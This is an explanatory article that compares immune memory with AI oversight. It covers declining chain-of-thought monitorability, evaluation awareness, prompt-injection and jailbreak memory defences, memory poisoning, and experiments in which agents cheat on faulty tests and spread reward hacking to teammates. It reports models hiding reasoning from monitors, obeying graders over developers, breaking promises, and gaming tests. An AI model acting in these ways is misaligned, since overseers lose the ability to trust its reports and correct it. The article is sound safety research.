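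An operator who builds a detector from a fake invoice should test it against the supplier's real ones. The immune system has few other ways to tell two molecules apart when they have the same shape, but the software around an agent can check whether the invoice came through the supplier's verified account and whether the bank details have changed.

### What a cell displays and what an agent writes

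Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. The model produces this text, and it may leave out what mattered most. It is a less direct view of what is happening inside than MHC display, in which MHC molecules carry actual pieces of the proteins a cell has made.

| | MHC class I display | Action log | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces it | The cell's protein-cutting and transport machinery | Software outside the agent | The agent's own model |
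| What it contains | Pieces of proteins the cell has made | Commands, files and messages | Whatever working the model writes down |
| What it leaves out | The purpose of the proteins | The agent's reasons | Anything the model works out without writing |
| Typical sign of failure | Fewer MHC molecules on the surface | Missing entries | Often none |

The last row matters most. A virus that blocks MHC display usually leaves a gap that natural killer cells can detect, but a model's reasoning can still read as a complete and sensible explanation after the model has left something out. The rule about missing records can catch a missing log entry, but not this kind of omission.

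*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes three properties that a monitor needs from written reasoning: legibility (a person can follow it), coverage (it contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer), and faithfulness (it reflects the model's actual reasoning). MHC display has good faithfulness because the fragments are physical samples, but poor coverage because each fragment is tiny and many proteins contribute few or none. Written reasoning is currently very legible, which makes it easy to overestimate its coverage and faithfulness.

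An agent's written reasoning is still very useful to monitors. A log may record that an agent created an account, while the reasoning may reveal that it did so to get a false identity. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, comes from reading models' reasoning. If written reasoning became less informative, monitors would lose their best evidence of intent.

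### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

AISI published evidence in December 2026 that this has begun. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One test measured how difficult a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

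A second test asked models to keep certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use. The same news report says Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both found their newest models harder to monitor than previous ones.

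In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured the same two abilities to investigate their causes: reasoning without writing and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Reasoning without writing improved as models got better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase control over the written reasoning, as could training on text written by other models.

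They describe both measures as imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem silently may still write out its working, and one that can control its reasoning may have no reason to. But they expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, even if no developer intends it, because the causes they identified are mostly things developers do to make models more capable.

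This also limits how far the rule about missing records can extend to reasoning. In the past, a difficult action with no written reasoning behind it would have been odd. As models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, more honest work will look like that, so missing reasoning will be weaker evidence of misbehavior. Action logs do not have this problem, because outside software can record every command however capable the agent becomes.

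Mathematics problems are also only a rough guide to misconduct, which may take hours of planning and many attempts. AISI thinks that monitoring is still useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a way to track the decline. It sets out a sequence of five conditions that must all hold for the monitoring of reasoning to work, and gives each one an indicator. If several indicators worsen together, the earliest in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed. An immunologist can study a herpesvirus in the same way, by finding the first step at which fragments stop moving towards the cell surface.

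The weakness is most serious when a monitor has little besides the model's reasoning to go on. Tests in 2026 found that monitoring can fail in such cases, as Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*. They also found that recent models get past monitors more often than earlier ones when researchers tell them to try.

### Attackers who revise

A monitor's targets can adapt because people revise their attacks, because training favours behaviour the monitor misses, or because an agent reasons about being watched. Pathogens are a reasonable parallel for the first two.

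Human attackers, like germs, can make many attempts. If a monitor has an independent 99% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. The number of attempts a defender allows can therefore matter as much as the detection rate. A monitor can count failed attempts from the same source and respond more strongly as they accumulate, as long as the attacker can't easily switch to a new source.

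Making each success harder also helps. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later one, about a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable in some way. Unlike a germ, a human attacker can also give up when the effort outweighs the likely gain.

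### Training that rewards what a monitor misses

The second kind of adaptation resembles immunoediting, in which the immune system removes the tumour cells it recognises and leaves the rest. No one has to intend it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes several ways it can affect a model's written reasoning. The most direct is to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, which may teach the model to write what the grader likes instead of what led to its decision. But such rewards could also teach the model to reason more safely, so the overall effect is uncertain.

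Pressure can also be indirect. The same parts of a model produce its reasoning and its final answer, so training the answer to look good may also change the reasoning. Even repairing the tasks in which a monitor has found cheating may favour cheating that the monitor misses over several training runs. These repairs still make sense if the developer keeps a separate monitor out of training, as recommended earlier.

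钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied whether a trained model follows what its developers want or what the grader rewards. The researchers made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each model then promised a supervisor not to edit a file, although finishing the task required editing it.

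The first copy broke its promise in 87% of cases and the second in 9%. Both mostly did what they believed the grader rewarded, even though they believed the leaders wanted otherwise. In ordinary training the grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model with this tendency would look exactly like one that shares the developers' aims. This result goes further than immunoediting, because the model's behaviour depended on a belief about its grader, and a tumour cell has no beliefs about what is selecting it.

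### Agents that consider whether they are being tested

Some bacteria detect chemical signals from the immune system and switch on different genes in response. Natural selection built that response over many generations, and a bacterium can't work out what an unfamiliar test is meant to detect. An AI agent can work this out within a single run, an ability that has no useful parallel in pathogens.

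Models now often consider whether they are being evaluated. In an AISI test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model did so in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching.

The 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 was sure it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result. But if a model does behave differently when it suspects a test, the results can be badly misleading. Suppose it misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 2% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured rate will be about 0.18%. If it suspects one in only 10% of its everyday work, the real rate there will be about 1.8%, ten times as high.

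The available experiments do not all support this. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and misstating the test's purpose made them worse.

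A small experiment on Anthropic's models fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding, though it seems at first to contradict it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The two results are compatible because the line revealed what the test was measuring as well as that it was a test. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one unusual task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

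Testers should therefore record what a model thinks a test is about, as well as whether it suspects one. They should also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as OpenAI has started to do. Good results are otherwise hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests after AISI's incident in July, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

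### How far the evidence can rule out misalignment

Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. The limitations it listed included the possibility that models might be aware of being evaluated more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believed.

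METR reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based partly on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

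The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says nothing was redacted and its conclusions did not change. Other companies' evidence may have similar problems. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the existing tests.

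If the risk seems low mainly because models have limited ability, that reason will weaken as they improve. The case for low risk would then depend more on safeguards and evidence of good alignment, while models' written reasoning becomes a less reliable source of that evidence.

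## Remembering past attacks

When an attacker keeps changing, a defender's memory of the last attack may not fit the next one. The immune system reduces this problem by improving some of its detectors during an infection and keeping them afterwards. Two recent defences for AI models copy parts of this process, and their results depend heavily on what they store.

### How the body keeps and improves its detectors

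Most of the T cells that fight an infection die when it is over. A small fraction become memory cells, according to *The interaction of innate immune and adaptive immune system*. *Perspectives on the Development of Immune Memory Associated with Vaccination* explains that these memory cells can survive without the antigen.

B cells, the lymphocytes that make antibodies, leave two kinds of descendants. Long-lived plasma cells settle in the bone marrow and keep releasing antibodies. Memory B cells rest until they meet their antigen again. *Low effectiveness of influenza vaccines vis-à-vis mechanism of protection by vaccines* reports that they then multiply and produce large amounts of tightly binding antibody within days. This memory can last for decades. Cvijović, Swift and Quake (2025) sampled antibody-producing cells from human bone marrow and concluded in *Long-term B cell memory emerges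 at uniform relative rates* that long-term memory forms routinely during an immune response, contrary to earlier results.

The later antibodies bind more tightly because of affinity maturation. Activated B cells gather in germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and spleen. As they divide, an enzyme changes about one in every thousand DNA letters in their antibody genes, roughly a million times the normal mutation rate. The cells then compete for antigen held on the surface of other cells. Those that bind it best collect the most, display its fragments to helper T cells and receive signals to divide again. Most of the others die. After several weeks of mutation and selection, the surviving cells can make antibodies that bind much more tightly than the first ones did.

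The mutations are random, and most do not help. The process works because the antigen is present, so every variant can be tested against it. T cells do not improve their receptors this way, so memory T cells keep the receptors they started with.

### Dividing effort among threats

The body has room for only a limited number of lymphocytes, so more cells for one germ means fewer for the others. Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2014), in *How a well-adapted immune system is organized*, calculated the division that minimises harm. In their simplest case, harm is proportional to the number of receptors a germ meets before one of them recognises it. If a share P of all receptors match the germ, that number averages 1/P. The expected harm from the next infection is then

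expected harm = Σ Qₐ / Pₐ, with all the shares Pₐ adding up to 1

Here Qₐ is the probability that the next infection is germ a. Adding a little effort against germ a reduces harm at the rate Qₐ/Pₐ². At the best division, this rate is the same for every germ, because otherwise moving effort from one germ to another would reduce harm further. The effort Pₐ should therefore be proportional to the square root of Qₐ, so a germ 100 times as common as another gets 10 times the effort.

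The table checks this for two germs, one of them 100 times as common as the other.

| Division of effort | Share for the common germ | Share for the rare germ | Encounters before recognition, common | Encounters before recognition, rare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Proportional to frequency | 99% | 1% | 1.01 | 101 | 2 |
| Square root of frequency | 91% | 9% | 1.1 | 11 | 1.2 |

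Equal and proportional division cause the same average harm for any number of germs. Square-root division reduces that harm by 40% in this example.

The result assumes that the number of receptors is fixed, each receptor recognises only one germ, and the frequencies are known and do not change. It also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of encounters, which is true only if the harm and the rate of encounters grow exponentially at the same speed. If harm grows as the number of encounters to the power α, effort should be proportional to Q^(1/(1+α)). With α = 3, when delay is very harmful, the germ that is 100 times as common gets only about 3 times the effort, compared with about 22 times when α = 0.5. If harm levels off after a while, the rarest germs should get no receptors.

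Severity counts in the same way as frequency. A germ that is 100 times rarer than another but does 100 times the harm deserves the same effort. Cross-reactivity changes which receptors the body should keep, because similar receptors cover many of the same germs, but the overall coverage still follows the rule.

A monitor has to ration people's time and expensive checks by large models, but it can run most simple rules on every action. Mayer and colleagues point out that the same square root appears in a model for screening suspicious individuals, which is closer to a monitor's work. Suppose reviewers have 110 hours a month to look for two equally harmful kinds of misconduct, one of them 100 times as common as the other. Under the square-root rule, they would spend 100 hours on the common kind and 10 on the rare one.

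This makes sense for misconduct that continues until someone finds it, because each review is another chance to stop it. It is a poor guide to irreversible acts. It also fails against attackers who learn how reviewers divide their time and switch to whatever gets checked least.

### When to strengthen a memory and when to drop it

The body has to estimate the frequencies from the infections it meets. In *How a well-adapting immune system remembers* (2018), Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues modelled this as a count for each germ. The count starts at a tiny value, goes up by one with every infection, and slowly drifts back toward that value because old experience becomes less relevant as germs change.

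In this model, each new encounter should add less than the one before. If the starting count is 0.0001 and protection follows the square root of the count, the first infection raises protection about 100-fold, the second by 41% and the eleventh by only 5%. Data from a booster vaccine against H5N1 influenza fit this pattern. Antibody levels rose steeply in people who had few antibodies beforehand, but hardly at all in people who had many. Simpler mechanisms could produce the same pattern, so the fit doesn't prove that the body makes this calculation.

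In the simulations without diminishing returns, every infection multiplied the matching cells by the same factor. Memory of the most common germs then took over much of the repertoire, and protection against everything else suffered. A monitor could have the same problem if it stored every confirmed attack as a separate example. Thousands of near-copies of one common attack could dominate its comparisons, so it should merge them.

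Forgetting made little difference early in life but helped later in life when germs changed quickly, and its exact speed mattered little. Storage is cheap for software, so the main reason to retire an old pattern is that it has begun causing false alarms. The operator can archive the pattern instead of deleting it.

The body also has a less specific kind of memory. After some infections and vaccinations, innate immune cells respond more strongly to unrelated germs for weeks or months, and sometimes a couple of years. An operator could similarly lower alarm thresholds for a few weeks after an attack, when the attacker is likely to try something else.

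### A defence that stores the structure of an attack

*AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies immune memory to prompt injection, focusing on planted requests that fit the user's stated goal. In its example, a user asks an agent to handle incoming requests for a quarterly financial report, and an outsider e-mails to ask for a copy. Sending it would complete the task, but the user wants to approve any sharing of internal documents outside the company and hasn't said so.

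A provenance gate could stop the e-mail by requiring approval for every message of this kind. AgentAntibody tries to learn from experience which cases this user cares about.

A language model first picks out every passage that could influence the agent, including harmless ones. It then describes each passage by three features, which together make up its "epitope": the requested action, how the request is presented, and how the request relates to the user's goal. The epitope leaves out names, addresses and amounts, so a stored pattern can match a new attack with different details.

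Each stored pattern, which the designers call an antibody, combines an epitope with a list of conditions that point to an attack, a list of benign exclusions, a threshold and a response. A benign exclusion is a circumstance that makes a similar request harmless, such as the user's explicit approval. The system scores how well a passage matches a pattern:

confidence = (intent match + presentation match + goal match) / 3 × G

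G is zero if any benign exclusion applies. Otherwise it is the share of the attack conditions that hold. In the example, the three matches are 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00, and all the conditions hold, so the confidence is 0.92, above the pattern's threshold of 0.75. The system holds back the e-mail and asks the user, while the agent keeps looking for the report.

The memory changes after the agent has acted:

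| Event | Change to the memory |
|---|---|
| The user reports a harmful action that no pattern matched | Adds a new pattern |
| The user reports a harmful action that a pattern matched but failed to stop | Strengthens the response and may widen the pattern |
| The user reports that the system wrongly blocked something | Adds a benign exclusion, narrows the pattern or raises its threshold |
| The system blocks something and the user gives no verdict | Records the event, but leaves the response and threshold alone |

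The last row helps prevent the runaway learning from false alarms described earlier. Before saving a change, the system also removes any remaining names and replays the incident to check that the new version handles it correctly.

These revisions, which Weng and colleagues call "maturation", have little in common with affinity maturation beyond the aim. A germinal centre tests huge numbers of random variants against one another, whereas AgentAntibody has a language model propose one deliberate change and tests it on one incident. AgentAntibody's method needs far fewer trials, but it depends on the model correctly identifying what went wrong.

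### What AgentAntibody's tests found

The tests covered nine simulated agents from three benchmarks: AgentDojo, AgentDyn and LatentBoundaryBench, which Weng and colleagues wrote. Each agent faced 80 attacks in sequence, starting with an empty memory. On average, 35.0% of the first five attacks succeeded, and 6.1% of all 80. That is about two successes in the first five attacks and three in the next 75. By the end, each memory held only 2.44 patterns on average, and most encounters reused an existing one.

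AgentAntibody also avoided much of the drop in completed tasks that Li and colleagues had found with other defences. On AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 58.8% to 11.7%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On AgentDojo, however, the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. Protection also varied by model, and with Gemini-3.1-Flash, 18.8% of attacks on AgentDyn still succeeded.

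Weng and colleagues then removed one part of the design at a time. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage of tasks completed under attack.

| Version | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | LatentBoundaryBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 3.8 / 57.5 | 11.7 / 42.8 | 2.5 / 99.0 |
| Stores the exact text of attacks | 10.4 / 51.6 | 27.5 / 45.3 | 100.0 / 99.5 |
| Aborts the task on a match | 2.8 / 13.8 | 7.5 / 12.3 | 2.5 / 21.0 |
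| Never revises a stored pattern | 6.1 / 54.2 | 18.7 / 41.1 | 5.6 / 99.0 |

On LatentBoundaryBench, storing exact text gave no protection, because the attacks were worded differently each time. Aborting the task stopped attacks as well as the full design did, but the share of tasks completed fell from 99.0% to 21.0%, because the legitimate work was in the same task as the attack. Revising the patterns helped on every benchmark, but on the two harder ones it helped less than storing them in abstract form.

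AgentAntibody has not yet been tested against attacks that adapt to it. Weng and colleagues drew their attacks at random from existing collections, shuffled them once and used the same order for every defence. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which attackers who tailored their methods got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90%.

The small number of stored patterns may also reflect the attacks more than the defence. Each agent in LatentBoundaryBench has only two unstated rules, and 40 of its 80 attacks break each one, so two good patterns could cover everything. AgentDyn has 28 attacks across three agents, so a sequence of 80 has to repeat many of them in different tasks. The results show that the system can recognise a familiar kind of attack in new words, but they give much less evidence about how many patterns it would need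 in a year of real use.

Each agent's memory needed little feedback. It could receive at most ten reports of successful attacks and ten of wrongly blocked actions. It probably used fewer than ten reports of successful attacks, since only about five of an average 80 attacks succeeded. But the benchmark's scoring program supplied these reports immediately and correctly. A real user may never discover that an agent sent a file to the wrong person, or may report it weeks later.

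More importantly, the memory gains a new pattern only after an attack has succeeded. That may be acceptable when an attack misdirects a calendar invitation, but not when it publishes a customer database. Weng and colleagues therefore also tested a "vaccinated" version. Three volunteers who had not seen the attacks each wrote three starting patterns per agent, using only general security knowledge. These patterns lowered the average attack success rate after 80 attacks to 2.0%. They also made the defence more restrictive. On AgentDyn, again with GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53.3% to 42.5%.

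### A memory for jailbreaks

*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a detector that uses memory of earlier prompts to recognize jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. The detector passes each new prompt through a language model and records the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers from its internal processing. It compares these numbers with those from earlier jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and labels the new prompt according to which group it resembles more. One AI agent then drafts a reply, and another checks both the reply and the label. The detector stores the result to use on later prompts.

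The paper's abstract reports 98% accuracy, but in the detailed results, average accuracy over six kinds of attack ranged from about 70% to 93% depending on the underlying model. For attacks translated into Zulu, it ranged from 19% to 92%.

A further test suggests that the memory contributed less than the paper's title implies. With Llama 2 as the underlying model, memory alone detected none of the attacks written in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. Adding memory to the two checking agents improved accuracy on four kinds of attack but lowered it on the other two, from 88% to 60% for Base64 and from 75% to 65% for the other. On average, the detector did no better with memory than without it. Leng and colleagues found, however, that accuracy rose over ten rounds of repeated attacks and stayed flat when they switched off updates to the memory.

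Both systems learn from repeated attacks, but each can recognise an attack only by the features it stores. A hidden state reflects a prompt's language and encoding as well as its purpose, so an encoded attack may produce a very different hidden state from the same attack in plain English. AgentAntibody's description of a passage's purpose should change less when the passage is reworded, provided the model writing the description understands the passage.

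AgentAntibody gets its labels mainly from the user's reports, whereas the jailbreak detector learns from the verdicts of its own agents, which leaves it more exposed to runaway learning. To limit this risk, the detector keeps new examples in a temporary store and promotes only the good ones.

### How memory can mislead

A person's first influenza infection affects their response to later strains for life. In 1960 the virologist Thomas Francis called this "original antigenic sin", and researchers now usually call it imprinting. When a new strain shares some features with the first one, memory cells respond before naive cells can. The memory cells make antibodies against the shared features, and fewer naive cells respond to the features that have changed. *Memory Cells in Infection and Autoimmunity* describes how influenza's mutations can therefore open gaps in a person's protection.

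Imprinting can also help. Gostic and colleagues (2016) studied severe human cases of two bird flu viruses, H5N1 and H7N9. Most people born before 1968 had first been infected by a relative of H5N1, and they were less likely to get seriously ill from it. Most people born later had first been infected by a relative of H7N9 and were better protected against that virus. The researchers estimated that a well-matched first infection prevented about 75% of severe cases.

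AgentAntibody could develop something similar. It adds a new pattern only when no existing one matches. If an old pattern partly fits a new kind of attack but fails to stop it, the system revises the old pattern, so the first few incidents may shape the memory for a long time. Weng and colleagues ran the attacks in only one order, so there is no direct evidence that this happens. Running them in several orders and comparing the final memories would be a simple test.

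Some evidence suggests that the order of attacks affects agents themselves. When Gadgil and colleagues planted an instruction to install outdated software in two agents' files, one agent obeyed it in 70% of trials and the other in 50%. Neither obeyed it in any trial when they had first faced a blatant attempt to steal a password-like key. The first attack may have made them more cautious, though there were only ten trials of each sequence.

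Measles causes the opposite problem. The virus destroys memories of other infections by infecting and killing memory cells. Mina and colleagues (2019) compared blood from 77 unvaccinated children before and after they caught measles, and found that the children had lost between 11% and 73% of their range of antibodies. Vaccination against measles did not have this effect.

Neural networks can also get worse at what they learned before when they are trained on new examples, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss when they adapted PromptArmor, an existing defence, to a new type of attack. It detected 74% of the more obvious attacks, down from 84%, and got no better at detecting the subtle ones. The study wasn't designed to measure forgetting, so the cause is uncertain.

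A list of separate patterns avoids this, since adding one leaves the others intact. The jailbreak detector's stored numbers, however, have meaning only for the model that produced them, so replacing that model would make the whole memory useless at once. An operator who has kept the original prompts can rebuild the memory by running them through the new model.

### False entries in the memory

An attacker may be able to write an entry of their choosing into a software monitor's memory. A germ can mislead immune memory but cannot do this. A false entry could cause the monitor to block harmless work or to accept a particular attack as harmless.

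The available experiments tested agents' general memory rather than the memory of a defence, but they show that harmful material can enter memory and affect later sessions. Dash and colleagues tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 cases in which outside material contained something that would be harmful to remember. OpenClaw stored it in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once stored, it affected a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Hermes saves more, and it loads its memory automatically at the start of each session.

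Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, overwrite their own trusted files with outside content. This is compatible with the result from Dash and colleagues, who used one open-weight model and counted any stored entry. Gadgil and colleagues used stronger models, and the trusted files held standing instructions, which the agents seemed to guard more carefully.

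Once a false entry was in those files, it tended to stay there. In tests that combined different attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 followed the planted instructions only 18% of the time, the lowest rate of the four models, but both planted entries were still present at the end of 93% of the sequences. In one case the model recognized an instruction as an attack, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. Asking first is reasonable, but a weaker model that opens the same file later may obey the instruction. A monitor that detects a false entry should therefore quarantine it immediately, so that no agent can use it while a person decides whether to delete it.

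*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes defences against this kind of attack as few and still emerging. Dash and colleagues recommend setting narrow rules about what may enter the memory, recording where each entry came from, and checking new entries before use. Gadgil and colleagues add that a person should review changes to the most influential files, and that less trusted entries should be able to supply facts but not override safety rules. Neither team tested these measures. The best evidence for recording origins comes from the provenance experiments described earlier.

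A defence's memory needs stricter rules than an agent's notes do, because it controls what the agent may do. AgentAntibody checks that each change fits the user's report, but it can't verify that the report is true, and Weng and colleagues describe no test with mistaken or malicious reports. Reports should therefore arrive through a channel that neither outside content nor the monitored agent can write to. Benign exclusions need the most protection, because just one can cancel a match completely. It would be sensible to require a person's approval for each new exclusion and to test the exclusion against every recorded attack.

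*MemHarmBench* (2026) is a useful model for such tests, although it is also about agents' general memory. It measures separately whether an agent encounters a planted instruction, keeps it, and later acts on it. An operator could measure the same three stages by sending false reports to a test copy of a defence. If false reports often enter the memory, the checks on new entries need work, even if no decision changes. If the reports do change decisions, the operator should also limit what a single entry can do.

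### Inspecting, copying and deleting memories

The body can't review and correct its immune memories. *The Etiology of IgE-Mediated Food Allergy* suggests that memory cells help some food allergies last a lifetime, and doctors have no way to find and remove just those cells. Long-term antibody memory is hard even to study, because the cells responsible live in the bone marrow.

Engineers can do much better if they choose a format people can read. A person could read two or three AgentAntibody patterns in a few minutes and notice an exclusion that makes no sense. The jailbreak detector's lists of numbers are just as easy to delete, but nobody can tell by reading them what they will match, so the operator needs to keep the original example beside each entry.

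Because a memory can be copied, the operator can test a change before relying on it. The operator can run the old and new versions on the same logs, examine every case where they disagree, and go back to the old version if the new one is worse. Agents can also share their defences easily by copying, but they can spread their mistakes the same way.

When the memory revises its own patterns, deleting a false report doesn't undo the changes it caused. The report may have widened one pattern, added an exclusion to another and raised the threshold of a third. The operator needs a dated history of every pattern, including the report that caused each change, so that the software can restore the last version from before the false report and reapply only the genuine reports that came after it.

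## Limiting spread between agents

Misbehaviour can spread between agents through the same channels that a shared defence would use. In the incidents of 2026, agents left notes and files for one another, but these do not show how much the contact changed the agents' behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that OpenAI's agents would probably have found their shared message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Experiments can separate the effect of contact from an existing inclination to cheat, because the researcher controls what each agent sees.

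### How one cheat leads to others

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six commercial models and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Honest agents therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, so any agent that passed it had cheated.

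Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each teammate's submitted code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the opening round, 33% of agents cheated even though the team record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the check accepted any code that passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and were not given it.

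A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison could mislead on its own, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its neighbours too. The team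 experiments make a causal explanation much more convincing, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw in them.

### Infection or imitation

A virus takes over a cell's machinery, whereas an agent that imitates others can already do what they do and learns from them that it works or that nobody objects.

Most of the evidence points to imitation. Vaid compared the code and found that every agent that cheated had written its own version. Labeling the acceptance as reversed by an audit lowered cheating from 96% to 68%, although the displayed code was the same.

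The effect also weakened outside the original conversation. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

The cheat showed agents how to pass a test that correct code could not pass, so permission does not fully explain why cheating spread. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. A single example also produced most of the effect, as a single exposure can in an infection. Epidemic models may therefore describe the spread reasonably well even if agents are imitating each other.

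The remedy depends on how misbehavior spreads. If it spreads like an infection, an operator would isolate or reset the agents that carry it. Resetting an agent that learned by imitation achieves little if it then reads the same record, so the operator has to change the record. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. An obvious further step is to hide rejected cheats from the agents while keeping a copy for investigators, but nobody has tested this yet.

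Warnings from honest teammates helped if they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it had been labelled as accepted. A monitor that detects a cheat should therefore warn the team and also block or reverse the cheat's acceptance.

### When cheating grows and when it fades

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained some agents until they cheated and then showed their work to others. They also derived a propagation factor for the early stage of the spread:

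propagation factor = kθ / u

Here k is the number of earlier passing solutions each agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats successfully when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is the chance that it passes when none of them is. If a small share x of the passing solutions are cheats, an agent has a chance of about kx of seeing one, so about kxθ of all attempts become new cheats. A share of about u of all attempts pass without cheating. The share of cheats in the next set of passing solutions is therefore about kθ/u times x, so cheats become rarer if kθ/u is below 1 and more common if it is above 1.

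Suppose each agent sees five solutions and θ is 10%. On easy tasks, where agents pass honestly 80% of the time, the factor is about 0.6 and cheating declines. On hard tasks, where they pass honestly 25% of the time, the factor is 2 and cheating grows, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat than on easy tasks.

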